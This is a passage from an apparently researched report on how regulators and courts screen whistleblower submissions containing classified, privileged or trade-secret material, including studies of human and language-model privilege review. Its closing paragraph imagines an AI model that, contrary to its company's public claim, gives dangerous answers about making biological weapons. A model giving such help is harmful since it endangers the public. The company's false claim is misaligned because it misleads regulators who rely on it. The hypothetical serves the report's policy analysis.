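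In criminal trials, a judge can check whether a substitute for classified material is adequate. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, prosecutors who must give the defense a classified document can ask the judge to let them remove the classified parts, or replace them with a summary or a statement admitting the facts they would tend to prove. If the defense wants to use classified information at trial, the judge must accept a substitute that leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make a defense. If the judge rejects the substitute and the government still refuses to disclose the information, the judge can dismiss charges or decide the disputed point against the government.

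Suppose prosecutors charge the chemical plant's manager with concealing the valve tests, and the manager argues in defense that the Top Secret annex required silence. The prosecutors might offer to admit that a government contract restricted what the company could say about the tank. The manager's lawyer could object that "restricted" is too vague, and the judge could require the prosecutors to admit that the contract prohibited any mention of the tests.

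A federal appeals court adapted this approach in 2004 for the trial of Zacarias Moussaoui, who was charged over the September 11 attacks. Moussaoui wanted testimony from captured members of al-Qaeda, but the government refused to produce them. The court told the trial judge to prepare substitutes from the government's summaries of their interrogations, keeping the original wording as far as possible. The defense would propose passages, and the government could ask to add others for completeness. An investigator who receives a tearline usually has no judge to consult and nobody to argue for a fuller version.

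### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

In May 2025, an intelligence employee filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, that included material too secret for most members of the intelligence committees to see. The employee alleged that Gabbard had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes, and that an intelligence agency's legal office had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department, also for political purposes.

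The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the complaint's existence on February 2, 2026. Fox wrote to the intelligence committees the same day, and Gabbard's office released his letter the following night, according to CNN's account, carried by the television station KRDO. The complainant's lawyers gave their own chronology in *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), a letter to Gabbard's general counsel from Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers.

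According to the lawyers, the complainant submitted a single page in mid-April 2025 and completed the filing on May 21. Fourteen days later, on June 4, acting inspector general Tamara Johnson concluded that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she couldn't determine whether they appeared credible. The complainant received this decision on June 6 and asked the same day for directions on contacting Congress. Johnson's acting counsel relayed the request to Gabbard's acting general counsel that day, and the inspector general's office asked again at least monthly.

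On June 9, after receiving new evidence, Johnson decided that the allegation about Gabbard did not appear credible. She still couldn't assess the one about the legal office. The complainant's lawyers wrote that they first learned of the June 9 decision from Fox's letter eight months later, although the law gives the inspector general three days to notify a complainant of each action.

Fox took over in October and raised the request with Gabbard on December 4. On January 30, 2026, nearly eight months after the complainant had asked for directions, Gabbard gave final approval to send the complaint to Congress. *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) puts the total wait at more than nine months, which is right only if the wait began with the single page in April.

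Fox's office delivered the complaint by hand to the "Gang of Eight", the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior members of the intelligence committees. They had to return it after reading it and could not take notes. Only one earlier urgent-concern complaint, in 2020, had needed hand delivery. Fox wrote that the intelligence report behind the new complaint was the most sensitive his office had ever received in such a case. The agency that produced the report would ordinarily have described it to the eight only in person.

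The eight did not see everything. In a February 24 letter to Gabbard (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two committees, complained that what they had read was heavily redacted. They said her office had also refused to show them the full intelligence report, citing executive privilege, which typically protects the president's deliberations with senior advisers. They called this refusal unprecedented for such a report.

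The press had reported that the intelligence involved a conversation about Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law, but Warner and Himes couldn't confirm this from the redacted complaint. They pointed out that agencies routinely mask Americans' names in intelligence reports. If a name was the only problem, masking it would have been enough.

#### Who caused the delay?

Gabbard denied hiding the complaint, saying that she had never possessed it and had first seen it two weeks earlier, when she reviewed it to decide how to share it securely (*Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*, Washington Examiner). She argued that the 21-day limit (14 days for the inspector general plus seven for the Director) applies only to complaints that are both urgent and credible.

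Fox attributed the delay to the complexity of the classified material, the government shutdown that began in October, and the change of inspector general. The Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for 'political purposes'* quotes his account of the December meeting, where Gabbard told him her former acting general counsel had never told her about the request. Fox also wrote that he would not have classed the complaint as urgent but respected Johnson's decision, according to PBS's *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*.

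The complainant's lawyers accused Gabbard of deliberate obstruction. Warner thought she had tried to bury the complaint and said the eight had negotiated with her for six months to see it. Senator Tom Cotton, the top Republican on the Senate committee, said her office had handled the material properly and lawfully.

Gabbard is probably right about the 21 days. In the inspector general's chart of the procedure, only complaints that appear credible go to the Director for forwarding within seven days. But this doesn't explain why the complainant had no directions, because a complainant needs them precisely when the inspector general hasn't found the complaint credible. Jack Dever, Gabbard's general counsel, correctly replied that the law sets no deadline for giving directions, but Congress can hardly have meant to let the Director wait indefinitely. Even if nobody told Gabbard about the request,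 her office had received it in June.

The two sides also disagree about who is responsible for the complaint's high classification. Dever blamed the complainant for putting highly classified intelligence on the intake form. The lawyers replied that the complainant deliberately left compartmented information off the original page, not knowing who would read it. They said the inspector general's investigators then asked for the evidence and told the complainant where and how to submit it.

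Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the form, but both sides seem to accept that a complaint can refer to a secret report without including it. If the lawyers' account is accurate, the inspector general already had a page that would have been much easier to show Congress, and the evidence could have been sent later under tighter control.

The complainant also needed directions from the person the complaint was about, and keeping the complaint separate from the evidence would not have solved that problem. Congress could set a deadline for the Director to give directions, or assign the task to another security official when the complaint concerns the Director.

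The complainant still had no directions when Warner and Himes wrote on February 24. By June 22, the intelligence community had an acting director, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lawmakers warn acting intelligence chief against major workforce changes*. The public record does not make clear whether the complainant was ever able to meet the committees.

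## How do safety regulators act on allegations that contain protected technical information?

A safety regulator's staff can usually read the technical secrets that an informant sends. Engineers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and radioactive materials, see confidential plant designs in their ordinary work, so they have less need than prosecutors for someone else to read the files first. Their rules mostly restrict what they do after reading the files, such as where they store a secret and whom they tell.

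Suppose a guard at a nuclear plant emails the NRC to report that a security camera keeps failing. The guard attaches the manufacturer's confidential manual and a map showing which part of the fence each camera covers. The manual is proprietary, and the map is probably Safeguards Information, a legal category for details of how a nuclear facility protects itself against theft and sabotage. Such information isn't classified, but officials may share it only with people who need it for their work and have passed a background check.

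### From the email to the review board

Any NRC employee can receive an allegation, and the directive for the agency's allegation program, *Management of Allegations* (2024), sets no threshold for accepting one. An allegation does not have to describe a potential violation, according to a presentation by Hawkins (2025), an NRC allegation coordinator.

The employee who opens the guard's email should forward it to an allegation coordinator within five calendar days and keep no copy once the coordinator has it.

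NRC staff also try to control how people send dangerous details. If a guard phones before sending a map that contains Safeguards Information, the employee who answers explains how to send it properly and arranges another channel if necessary. If the guard has already emailed the map to an ordinary inbox, the employee has to follow the separate security rules that the NRC (2014) issued for such material.

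The coordinator files everything the guard sent, without a filter team removing anything, and restricts the file to staff who need it. NRC staff may store proprietary documents in the agency's main document system under a non-public label, but they must keep allegation information out of it. The coordinator also enters a summary in a tracking database, leaving out names, Safeguards Information and proprietary content. The guard's entry might read "failure to repair security equipment", which lets managers follow the case without opening the map.

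A review board normally meets within 30 days. It includes a senior manager, the coordinator and at least one other responsible person. Agency investigators and lawyers should also attend if the allegation involves deliberate wrongdoing or retaliation. The board decides how serious the concern is and whether to inspect, investigate, ask the plant for information or refer the matter elsewhere. Until then, staff generally don't test the allegation or discuss it with the plant.

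If a danger needs immediate action, the regulator's staff normally phone the licensee, the company that holds the plant's license, immediately and confirm the problem in writing later. They may do this even if the call could expose the informant or alert a suspect. If the case also involves deliberate wrongdoing, investigators advise on how a warning would affect their work, but the office responsible for safety decides whether to give it.

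### Restating the concern

In less urgent cases, the NRC still prefers to ask the licensee for information, because the company has the equipment and records at hand and is primarily responsible for safety. The request must contain enough detail for the company to evaluate the problem, but nothing that could identify the informant. Suppose the guard wrote:

> I was on the north gate on the night of May 4 when camera 12 went dark for the third time. I've told my sergeant twice.

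The letter to the company might read:

> We have received a concern that the plant does not promptly repair security cameras. Please review all camera failures and repairs since January 1.

The company knows where its own cameras are, so this version, unlike a tearline, doesn't need to hide the technical secret from it. It leaves out the gate, the date and the sergeant to protect the guard. But the company might now report a respectable average repair time that hides the problem with camera 12.

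To guard against a superficial answer, the NRC requires the company to state how many people it interviewed and what it asked them, explain why its samples were large enough, and describe the reviewers' independence. NRC staff then check some of the answer themselves and can inspect the plant if the company's review was inadequate. The letter stays off the public docket. If the rules for allegations and for security information conflict, staff follow the stricter rule.

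The board generally shouldn't send a request if the necessary detail would identify an informant who objects, or if the company could use that detail to undermine an investigation. The same applies when the request would go to the senior managers accused in the allegation, or when another agency supplied the information and doesn't want it released.

After a February 2009 panel discussion, the watchdog group POGO wrote a letter objecting to an earlier version of this policy, which told staff to refer "as many allegations as possible" to licensees. POGO wanted staff to refer as few as possible. The current directive has more conditions, but part of POGO's concern remains because the company still judges itself. NRC staff may check its answer by confirming that the procedures and calculations it cites exist and apply. They would catch an invented document this way, but could easily miss that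 a real one leaves out relevant facts.

The regulator can conduct an inspection without telling the company exactly what the guard reported. Inspectors who aren't assigned to the allegation can learn about the issue but not the guard's identity. Their reports should discuss the cameras without mentioning that anyone complained. A regional administrator or headquarters office director must approve telling the company that an allegation prompted the inspection.

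Inspectors can also make an informant harder to identify by questioning many people. At the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, allegations from onsite sources rose from four in 2023 to 20 in 2024, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. An inspection team interviewed about 75 people in operations and concluded that senior managers' behavior had left most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command. The agency could rely on those interviews instead of repeating any one informant's account. Dangerous technical detail was not the main difficulty at Saint Lucie, but an inspector checking an allegation about one security camera could similarly examine every camera on the fence.

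The NRC does not promise informants complete secrecy. A court order, a request from Congress or a wrongdoing investigation may require it to identify them, and it always names the complainant when it investigates retaliation. It does withhold allegation counts for individual companies that handle radioactive materials, other than those that make nuclear fuel, because a small workforce makes an informant easier to identify.

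### What the informant hears back

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sends most informants a letter explaining what it found. A guard who reports a camera fault will probably learn less, because the reply could help an attacker. If the fault might affect plants across the industry, the NRC will repeat the concern in its letter but give no details of its evaluation or conclusion.

According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Allegation Program*, if the fault would be a more than minor problem at one plant, staff will disclose in the letter whether the review found anything, but not whether a finding relates to the guard's concern. For a minor fault, they will give the conclusion but omit what the plant did in response. Staff choose the level of detail as if the allegation were true, so a vague letter doesn't reveal whether the guard was right.

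A current member of the plant's security force who normally has access to protected information can ask for more detail about a problem limited to that plant, but not about an industry-wide weakness. An informant can dispute the NRC's conclusions and have the board meet again, but a guard who reports an industry-wide weakness, the most serious kind, has the least information to support a challenge.

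### How many allegations, and how long they take

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 in 2023, and most contained one to three concerns. It substantiated 18 percent of closed reactor cases and 39 percent of closed radioactive materials cases, though some 2024 concerns were still open. The annual report doesn't separately count allegations that included Safeguards Information or proprietary content, so these rates can't show whether withholding detail weakens an inquiry.

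The NRC aims to finish simpler cases, those that don't involve wrongdoing or retaliation, within six months, according to its *Backgrounder on Allegations*. In 2002, its goals for technical allegations were to close 70 percent within 150 days, 90 percent within 180 and all within 360.

The 2024 report gives no average closing time, but some cases take much longer than six months. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* lists six allegations from 2024 and eight from 2025 about the Columbia plant in Washington State. Two of the six and four of the eight were still open in January 2026, according to the NRC's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received*. Columbia receives more allegations than most plants, and some of its open cases may involve investigations, which can take up to a year. NRC investigators opened 90 cases and closed 98 in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according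 to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026).

### Trade secrets at the Environmental Protection Agency

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faces a similar problem with industrial chemicals. Suppose the technician from the chemical company sends the agency the secret formula of the liquid in the storage tank, along with a toxicity study that the company never reported. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA staff may use confidential formulas in their official duties to protect health or the environment, or to enforce the law. In public, they can use a generic name that describes the chemical's structure without identifying it exactly, such as "brominated aromatic ester".

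Congress gave the toxicity study much less protection than the formula. Under the act, a company generally can't keep health and safety studies confidential, except for parts that reveal how it makes a chemical or the proportions of a mixture. The EPA must disclose even the formula if this is necessary to protect people from an unreasonable risk. It normally gives the company 15 days' notice but can skip this if the harm is imminent and substantial.

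Because a trade secret loses its value mainly when it is released, the EPA can investigate quietly and notify the company only when the agency wants to publish the information. That notice may still expose the technician if few employees knew about the study.

Federal employees who disclose confidential business information without legal authority can also be prosecuted under the Trade Secrets Act. They face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be dismissed. The act covers information that employees learn through their work, so it protects the company's valve drawings even if an insider supplied them. Congress created a separate offense, with the same maximum prison term, for disclosing information that the EPA obtains under the chemicals law.

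A federal appeals court held in *United States v. Wallington* (1989) that an official can be convicted only if they know the information is confidential. That would be harder to prove for an unmarked drawing from a shared drive than for one that intake staff have labeled. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that a company can't sue under the act, although it can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information. The review can prevent the release only if the company learns of the decision beforehand.

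### Protection for the person who sends the secret

The technician also needs protection, since the company could sue over the drawings. In 2016, Congress added section 1833(b) to Title 18 of the US Code. It gives individuals immunity under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets in court documents filed under seal.

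An insider who invokes the immunity can still spend some time in court because of the word "solely." In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He invoked the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because the court did not yet know what he had taken and why.

The immunity also covers only reports of a suspected violation of the law. The NRC accepts safety concerns that don't involve a potential violation, but an engineer who reveals a trade secret to report a dangerous but legal practice may not be immune. The immunity doesn't excuse hacking or breaches of the laws on classified information either. It is limited to trade secret law, so the company might still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement, though a court could refuse to enforce an agreement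 that stops someone from reporting a crime.

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which now also covers breaches of the EU's AI Act, sets a clearer limit on how much an insider may send. It protects people who disclose trade secrets if they have reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. A technician in Europe who sends drawings of the failed valve is therefore safer than one who sends drawings of every valve the company makes.

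Article 16 bars the authority from using or disclosing trade secrets in the drawings for purposes "going beyond what is necessary for proper follow-up". An inspector could compare the drawings with the installed valve, and could probably show them to an outside engineer if nobody at the authority understood them. The inspector could not pass the design to a state-owned manufacturer.

The EU Whistleblower Directive requires member states to penalize anyone who reveals an informant's identity in breach of Article 16. It doesn't expressly require a penalty for misusing a trade secret, so any punishment for an official who does so depends on national law. The directive also doesn't change the rules on legal privilege and classified information, so an authority can't rely on Article 16 to read a lawyer's privileged email.

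For personal data, Article 17 goes further than a limit on use by barring authorities from collecting data that are manifestly irrelevant to a report. They must delete without undue delay any such data they collect by accident. If the technician's folder includes colleagues' medical records, someone at the authority has to read enough of them to see that they are irrelevant. A staff rota is harder to judge, because it may seem irrelevant until an inspector asks who was on duty when the valve failed.

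## How often does screening let protected material through?

None of the agencies described so far appears to publish an error rate for its screening. The evidence comes from screening failures that somebody noticed and from tests in which researchers compared reviewers' decisions with an answer key. The failures are good evidence of how screening goes wrong, but only the tests can measure how often. Many of the tests covered a related task, such as finding the documents relevant to a lawsuit.

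### Three failures that came to light

In September 2025, a federal grand jury in Virginia indicted James Comey, a former FBI director, for making a false statement to Congress and obstructing it. The prosecution relied heavily on messages between Comey and Daniel Richman, a law professor and friend who became one of his lawyers in May 2017. The FBI had seized Richman's files in 2019 and 2020 while investigating him over a leak, and it closed the case without charges. Magistrate Judge William Fitzpatrick reconstructed what happened to the files in *United States of America v. James B. Comey, Jr.*, an opinion available on FindLaw.

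The original screen was flawed because the government let Richman and his university identify privileged material but never asked Comey, who held the privilege as the client. Fitzpatrick thought it unreasonable to expect Richman to protect Comey's interests, since Richman was under investigation himself and had his own lawyer.

On September 12, 2025, an FBI agent searched copies of Richman's phone and tablet for his conversations with Comey. The deadline for charging Comey was 18 days away. The government had not sought a new warrant, and Fitzpatrick saw no sign of precautions against collecting privileged messages. A second agent read the results and realized that some might be privileged. On September 25, that agent gave the lead agent on the case a "limited overview" of them. The lead agent testified to the grand jury the same day and was its only witness. Prosecutors did not ask a court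 to approve a filter protocol until October 13.

The screening came too late. The second agent did what a good reviewer should do, but the lead agent had already heard the material in September, and the only useful response by then was to take him off the case. Nobody did, and the filter team set up in October could not undo his exposure.

It is unclear how much damage this did. Fitzpatrick did not immediately recognize any overtly privileged messages in the grand jury record, though he worried that the lead agent's knowledge had shaped the presentation. According to Wittes (2025) in *The Situation*, a column highly critical of the prosecution, prosecutors replied that Fitzpatrick may have misread some facts, including whether the agent had been exposed at all.

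Fitzpatrick gave the defense the first look at the files and barred the government from reviewing them until the court had resolved any privilege disputes. On November 17, he ordered prosecutors to hand over the grand jury record. Tucker (2025), in *Judge scolds Justice Department for 'disturbing pattern of profound investigative missteps'*, called that order the most blistering assessment of the case by a judge up to that point. The trial judge put the order on hold while the government objected.

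A judge then dismissed the case because the government had not lawfully appointed the prosecutor, as Goudsward (2026) explains in *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases*. At the appeal hearing in September 2026, two of the three judges seemed to agree with the dismissal, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*. The dismissal did not settle whether the privileged messages had tainted the indictment.

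Screening can also withhold too much, as it did in the 2021 trial of Michael Avenatti. Prosecutors in California accused Avenatti, a lawyer, of stealing millions of dollars from his clients. The government had copies of his firm's computer servers, which were full of client files, so a filter team kept them from the prosecutors. The servers also held accounting data that might have helped Avenatti show what he had spent on his clients' cases. The prosecutors did not have the data and never gave it to him. Several weeks into the trial, Judge James Selna declared a mistrial, though he did not find that the prosecutors had acted deliberately. Avenatti pleaded guilty to some of the charges the following year.

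In the Avenatti case, no protected material leaked, but the sorting failed because the filter team was looking for documents to withhold from the prosecution and nobody was looking for documents that the government owed the defense. An agency that quarantines a whistleblower's folder could similarly miss the warning in it if the people guarding the folder have no duty to look for one.

The SEC's failure involved its own memos. Enforcement staff argue some cases before the agency's commissioners, while separate adjudication staff advise the commissioners on how to decide them. The law keeps these roles apart for the same reason that a judge's clerk doesn't share drafts with the prosecutor. In April 2022, the SEC disclosed that it had not properly restricted a database, and that administrative staff in enforcement had opened adjudication memos. These staff had also emailed memos to colleagues,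 who in many cases saved them in enforcement's files. The SEC maintained that this had not affected its cases, but in June 2023 it dismissed 42 pending cases.

That was a failure of access control, not a misjudgment about a document. The memos were open from the start to people who should not have had access, so even the most careful filter attorney could not have prevented it.

### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

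Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many screens took place and how many failed. Nobody seems to count the screens that agencies run, and courts see only the failures that someone detects and considers worth litigating. Five known leaks among 1,000 filter reviews would mean a failure rate of 0.5 percent if every leak came to light, but 50 percent if only one in a hundred did.

Detection also depends on who can see the files. In *Lek*, the defendant's lawyer caught the stray attachments. With a confidential tip, no such lawyer may ever see the files, so an agency could improperly read privileged letters for years without any error appearing in the public record. A careful agency that logs its mistakes will therefore look worse than a careless one that doesn't.

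The famous disputes in *Harbor Healthcare* and the Natanson case also don't belong in a count of screening failures, because neither ruling depended on a filter team having let protected material through. The judges were deciding whether the government should keep or read the material.

### How well people do it

Researchers usually score a review on recall, the share of protected documents it finds, and precision, the share of the documents it flags that are protected. A review with low recall lets protected documents through to investigators, and one with low precision withholds evidence they were entitled to see.

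Both scores require an answer key, and for privilege that key is somebody's opinion. In 2010, the Legal Track of TREC, a long-running series of search-technology tests organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), included a privilege review. Teams searched about 1.3 million emails, which federal regulators had obtained from Enron, for any that a party could withhold as privileged or work product. A senior litigator made the final decision on which emails qualified. One team recorded in NIST's *Runs* that it had followed that lawyer's "relatively narrow view of privilege". A team with a broader but legally defensible view might have scored worse.

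Jyothi Vinjumur, Douglas Oard and a colleague later examined how reliable the TREC answer key was. They compared two sources of error: reviewers labeling emails differently than the senior litigator would have, and chance in which emails the organizers sampled for checking. The reviewers' inconsistent labels caused more error.

In Britain, Graham McDonald and colleagues worked on government records that officials must check before release. Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, credit them with developing, in 2014, the first software classifier for the international relations and personal information exemptions in the UK's freedom of information law. In a 2020 study, McDonald's group found that reviewers worked faster and more accurately when they could see the software's predictions.

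Reviewers often disagree about which documents to flag. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) collects figures for overlap, the number of documents both reviewers flagged divided by the number at least one flagged. Overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.35. In one of the older studies the paper cites, two teams rechecked a company's response to a Justice Department demand for documents, and each team's overlap with the original review was only about 0.16. These reviewers were looking for relevant documents rather than privileged ones.

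The figure closest to a sensitivity review comes from a state archivist who judged the same records twice. His two sets of decisions about which records were restricted had an overlap of 0.64.

Overlap scores look worse than they are, so it helps to convert them into recall. If two reviewers flag the same number of documents and their overlap is *J*, each finds 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of the documents the other flagged. At an overlap of 0.35, one professional graded against another would have about 52 percent recall. The archivist graded against himself would have about 78 percent. A privilege screen with 99 percent recall would have to agree with the answer key far more closely than the archivist agreed with his own earlier work. Reviewers may agree more easily on privilege when a document carries a law firm's letterhead, but judgment calls, such as whether an email to an in-house lawyer mainly sought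 legal advice, are probably no easier than the archivist's.

Cormack and Grossman's main data came from a test by the law firm Redgrave, using 45,004 documents from opioid lawsuits. Junior contract lawyers coded all of them for relevance, and an expert independently coded a random sample of 1,000. Measured against the expert's coding, the junior lawyers had 66 percent recall and 39 percent precision, while an AI tool had 88 percent recall and 29 percent precision. But the expert found only 73 relevant documents, so the tool's true recall could plausibly be between 78 and 94 percent. An agency would want a much larger sample before relying on such a figure.

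### How well language models do it

The most direct recent test of language models on attorney-client privilege is *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026), which used 5,000 invented documents labeled by two lawyers. Working alone, an agent running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, found 74 percent of the privileged documents (recall), and 81 percent of the documents it flagged were privileged (precision). Lawyers who read every document reached 96 percent recall and 97 percent precision.

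The agent also classified each document ten times and passed it to a lawyer when its answers varied too much. Recall rose to 88 percent and precision to 91 percent when lawyers handled about 24 percent of the documents. Recall rose to 92 percent when they handled 48 percent.

The lawyers' scores are much higher than the agreement figures for real documents would suggest, probably because invented documents are tidier. Sinha and colleagues also define "privilege-waiver risk" as the share of privileged documents that the system wrongly clears, and give it as 8.3 percent for the agent alone. That is inconsistent with the agent's 74 percent recall, which means it misses 26 percent of them. It is safer to conclude that unsure cases are worth sending to a lawyer than to rely on the exact size of the improvement.

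Larooij and Graus tested language models on real documents, but for a different privilege. The deliberative process privilege protects officials' internal debate before a decision, so that they can speak frankly. The test used 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House papers, and reviewers had marked 29 percent of the sentences as protected. A small model, Qwen3.5 9B, reached 80 percent recall and 54 percent precision with the instructions that worked best for it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 81 and 55 percent with a single plain question. In earlier work, BERT, an older type of language model trained on labeled examples, had reached 71 percent recall and 73 percent precision.

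A model's detection rate for sentences can differ from its rate for whole documents. If a memo has three protected sentences and the model detects each with 80 percent probability, independently, it will almost certainly detect at least one and flag the memo. The chance that it detects all three is only about 51 percent, so the model may be accurate enough to decide which memos to hold back but not to redact them.

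Other recent tests leave the question of privilege mostly open. Huffman, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Exploiting the Randomness of Large Language Models (LLM) in Text Classification Tasks* that models can find privileged documents effectively and that exploiting the randomness in their answers improves accuracy. ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy* reviews several tests by companies that sell legal software. In one, a model found 26 of 27 relevant documents but flagged 58 documents in total. Another test, of 78 documents, included privilege decisions, but the company didn't publish separate recall and precision for them.

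Lawyers who have used these tools also report that the tools flag too much. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) describes an antitrust case with roughly 500,000 documents, where an AI tool cut the estimated cost of review by about 75 percent. Before the tool could start, an Arnold & Porter lawyer spent nearly two weeks working out which people and firms in the documents were on the client's side. The tool then flagged broadly, and people still had to check its decisions.

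Newer models will presumably interpret documents more accurately than those in these tests, but screening will still require the list of lawyers, which an agency often lacks when it receives material from a whistleblower.

Software can also miss information that is easier to identify than privileged material. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four tools for detecting personal information on 1,773 hand-annotated documents. Presidio found 97 percent of the documents with Social Security numbers and Google's tool found 93 percent, but Amazon's found 77 percent and Microsoft's 70 percent. The researchers recorded eleven kinds of sensitive information, seven of which none of the tools could detect.

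Tests on classified text can overstate how accurate screening software is. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) warns that training documents often still contain their classification codes and distribution notices. A model can learn to spot those labels, score very well, and then fail on a document without them, such as an email into which an insider has retyped a few secret lines.

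### What the percentages mean for a folder

If 500 of 10,000 documents from the chemical company are protected, a reviewer with 90 percent recall and 60 percent precision finds 450 of the protected documents and misses 50. Those 450 are 60 percent of everything the reviewer flags, so the reviewer flags 750 documents, 300 of them wrongly. The investigating team receives the other 9,250, including the 50 protected documents the reviewer missed.

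The reviewer has judged 96.5 percent of the documents correctly, but that figure does not show how the reviewer handled the company's 50 letters. Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how much protected material there is. If only 50 of the 10,000 documents were protected and the reviewer made errors at the same rates, the reviewer would find 45 of them and wrongly flag about 314 others. Precision would fall from 60 percent to about 13 percent.

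A second reviewer with the same error rates helps less than one might expect. If the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, the second would catch 90 percent of the 50 missed documents and leave 5. But reviewers tend to miss the same documents, such as a lawyer's notes with no name on them. If each misses a share *m* of the protected documents and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that gets past both is:

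*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With *m* at 0.1 and *r* at one third, the result is 0.04, or 20 of the 500 documents. The table applies the same correlation to wrongful flags and assumes that both reviewers read everything.

| How the reviewers' errors are related | Withhold if either flags: missed | Withhold if either flags: wrongly withheld | Withhold only if both flag: missed | Withhold only if both flag: wrongly withheld |
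|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 5 | about 590 | 95 | about 9 |
| Partly correlated | 20 | about 494 | 80 | about 106 |
| Identical | 50 | 300 | 50 | 300 |

The rule for settling disagreements between reviewers matters as much as having a second reviewer. If one flag is enough to withhold a document, fewer protected documents get through, but investigators lose more evidence. If both reviewers must flag a document to withhold it, more protected documents get through than with a single reviewer.

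When Larooij and Graus added a second model to criticize the first and a third to settle disagreements, the small model's recall fell from 80 to 46 percent, while precision barely improved. In disagreements where the third model sided with the critic, the change wrongly cleared 476 protected sentences and rescued only 129. With Gemini, the same arrangement reduced recall only from 76 to 73 percent.

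The second reviewer's knowledge also matters. Two filter attorneys with the same list of names will miss many of the same documents, whereas the company's own lawyer would recognize the unsigned notes immediately.

The right level of caution depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Oard, Vinjumur and Fabrizio Sebastiani proposed in 2018 that parties to a lawsuit put a price on each kind of error and on each hour of human review, then have people review the documents where checking would save the most money. An agency could do the same, although it would find it hard to put a price on leaking the release calculation.

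An agency can estimate how many protected documents its reviewer missed by having an expert reread a random sample of what the reviewer cleared. In the example, a sample of 500 from the 9,250 cleared documents would contain two or three protected ones on average. It would have about a 6 percent chance of containing none, so a clean sample is encouraging but doesn't prove that nothing got through. The check also misses any protected document that the expert doesn't recognize.

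### Does using an AI tool give up the protection?

An agency that wants software to do the first sort has to consider where the documents go. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarizes decisions from early 2026 in which four federal trial courts disagreed about litigants' use of AI tools.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a New York court held that a criminal defendant's written exchanges with a public chatbot had neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection. The chatbot was not a lawyer, and its privacy policy allowed the provider to train on users' messages and share them with others. The defendant's lawyer also had not asked him to use it.

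In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan court upheld work-product protection for a plaintiff who represented herself and used ChatGPT to prepare her case. A party waives that protection by disclosing material to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one, and the court regarded AI programs as "tools, not persons". A Colorado court agreed in *Morgan v. V2X* that using AI need not forfeit the protection. It distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case, because the civil rules expressly protect a party's own preparation as well as a lawyer's.

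The Colorado court still ordered the plaintiff to name the tool he had used. It also barred both sides from putting confidential information into an AI system unless the provider's contract prohibited training on the information, allowed disclosure to others only where the service required it and under equivalent protection, and required deletion on request. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, a Kansas court banned public AI tools for everything the parties exchanged as evidence, confidential or not, because nobody could reliably get the data back.

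None of these cases concerned a government reviewer screening an insider's files, and one trial court's ruling doesn't bind another. *Heppner* and *Warner* were about people using AI to prepare their own cases. If a filter attorney pasted the chemical company's legal advice into a public chatbot, the company would probably keep its privilege, because the attorney, like the technician, can't waive it. But the company would have a new complaint about how the government handled its secrets, and an official who uploaded the valve drawings without authority might be prosecuted under the Trade Secrets Act.

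*Warner* suggests an argument an agency might try. If an AI program is a tool and not a person, software could set aside the likely privileged letters before any government lawyer reads them. That would reduce the harm King saw in the Baltimore case, where the filter team read other clients' mail. It would not answer his objection that judges, rather than prosecutors, should decide what is privileged, because prosecutors would still choose and run the software. Someone would also have to read a sample of the letters to check that the software had sorted them correctly.

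The Colorado conditions are a sensible minimum for an agency that uses an outside provider, although a contract is little help once someone has stolen hazardous or classified content from the provider's servers. An agency can avoid sending files to a provider by running a model on its own isolated computers. Larooij and Graus chose their small model for this reason, and it ran on a single graphics card with almost the same recall as Google's commercial model.

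## What might an AI whistleblower submit, and what do AI laws say about handling it?

A folder from an AI company can hold as many kinds of secrets as the chemical company's folder, and some are more dangerous to copy. Suppose an AI company has told the public that its new model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. An engineer who tested the model knows that it can, and sends a regulator the whole project folder. It contains the test report, staff messages about the result, a lawyer's opinion on whether the company must report it, notes on how the company trained the model, the code for its safety filter, and a copy of the model itself. It also contains customers' conversations with an earlier version and transcripts of the dangerous answers.

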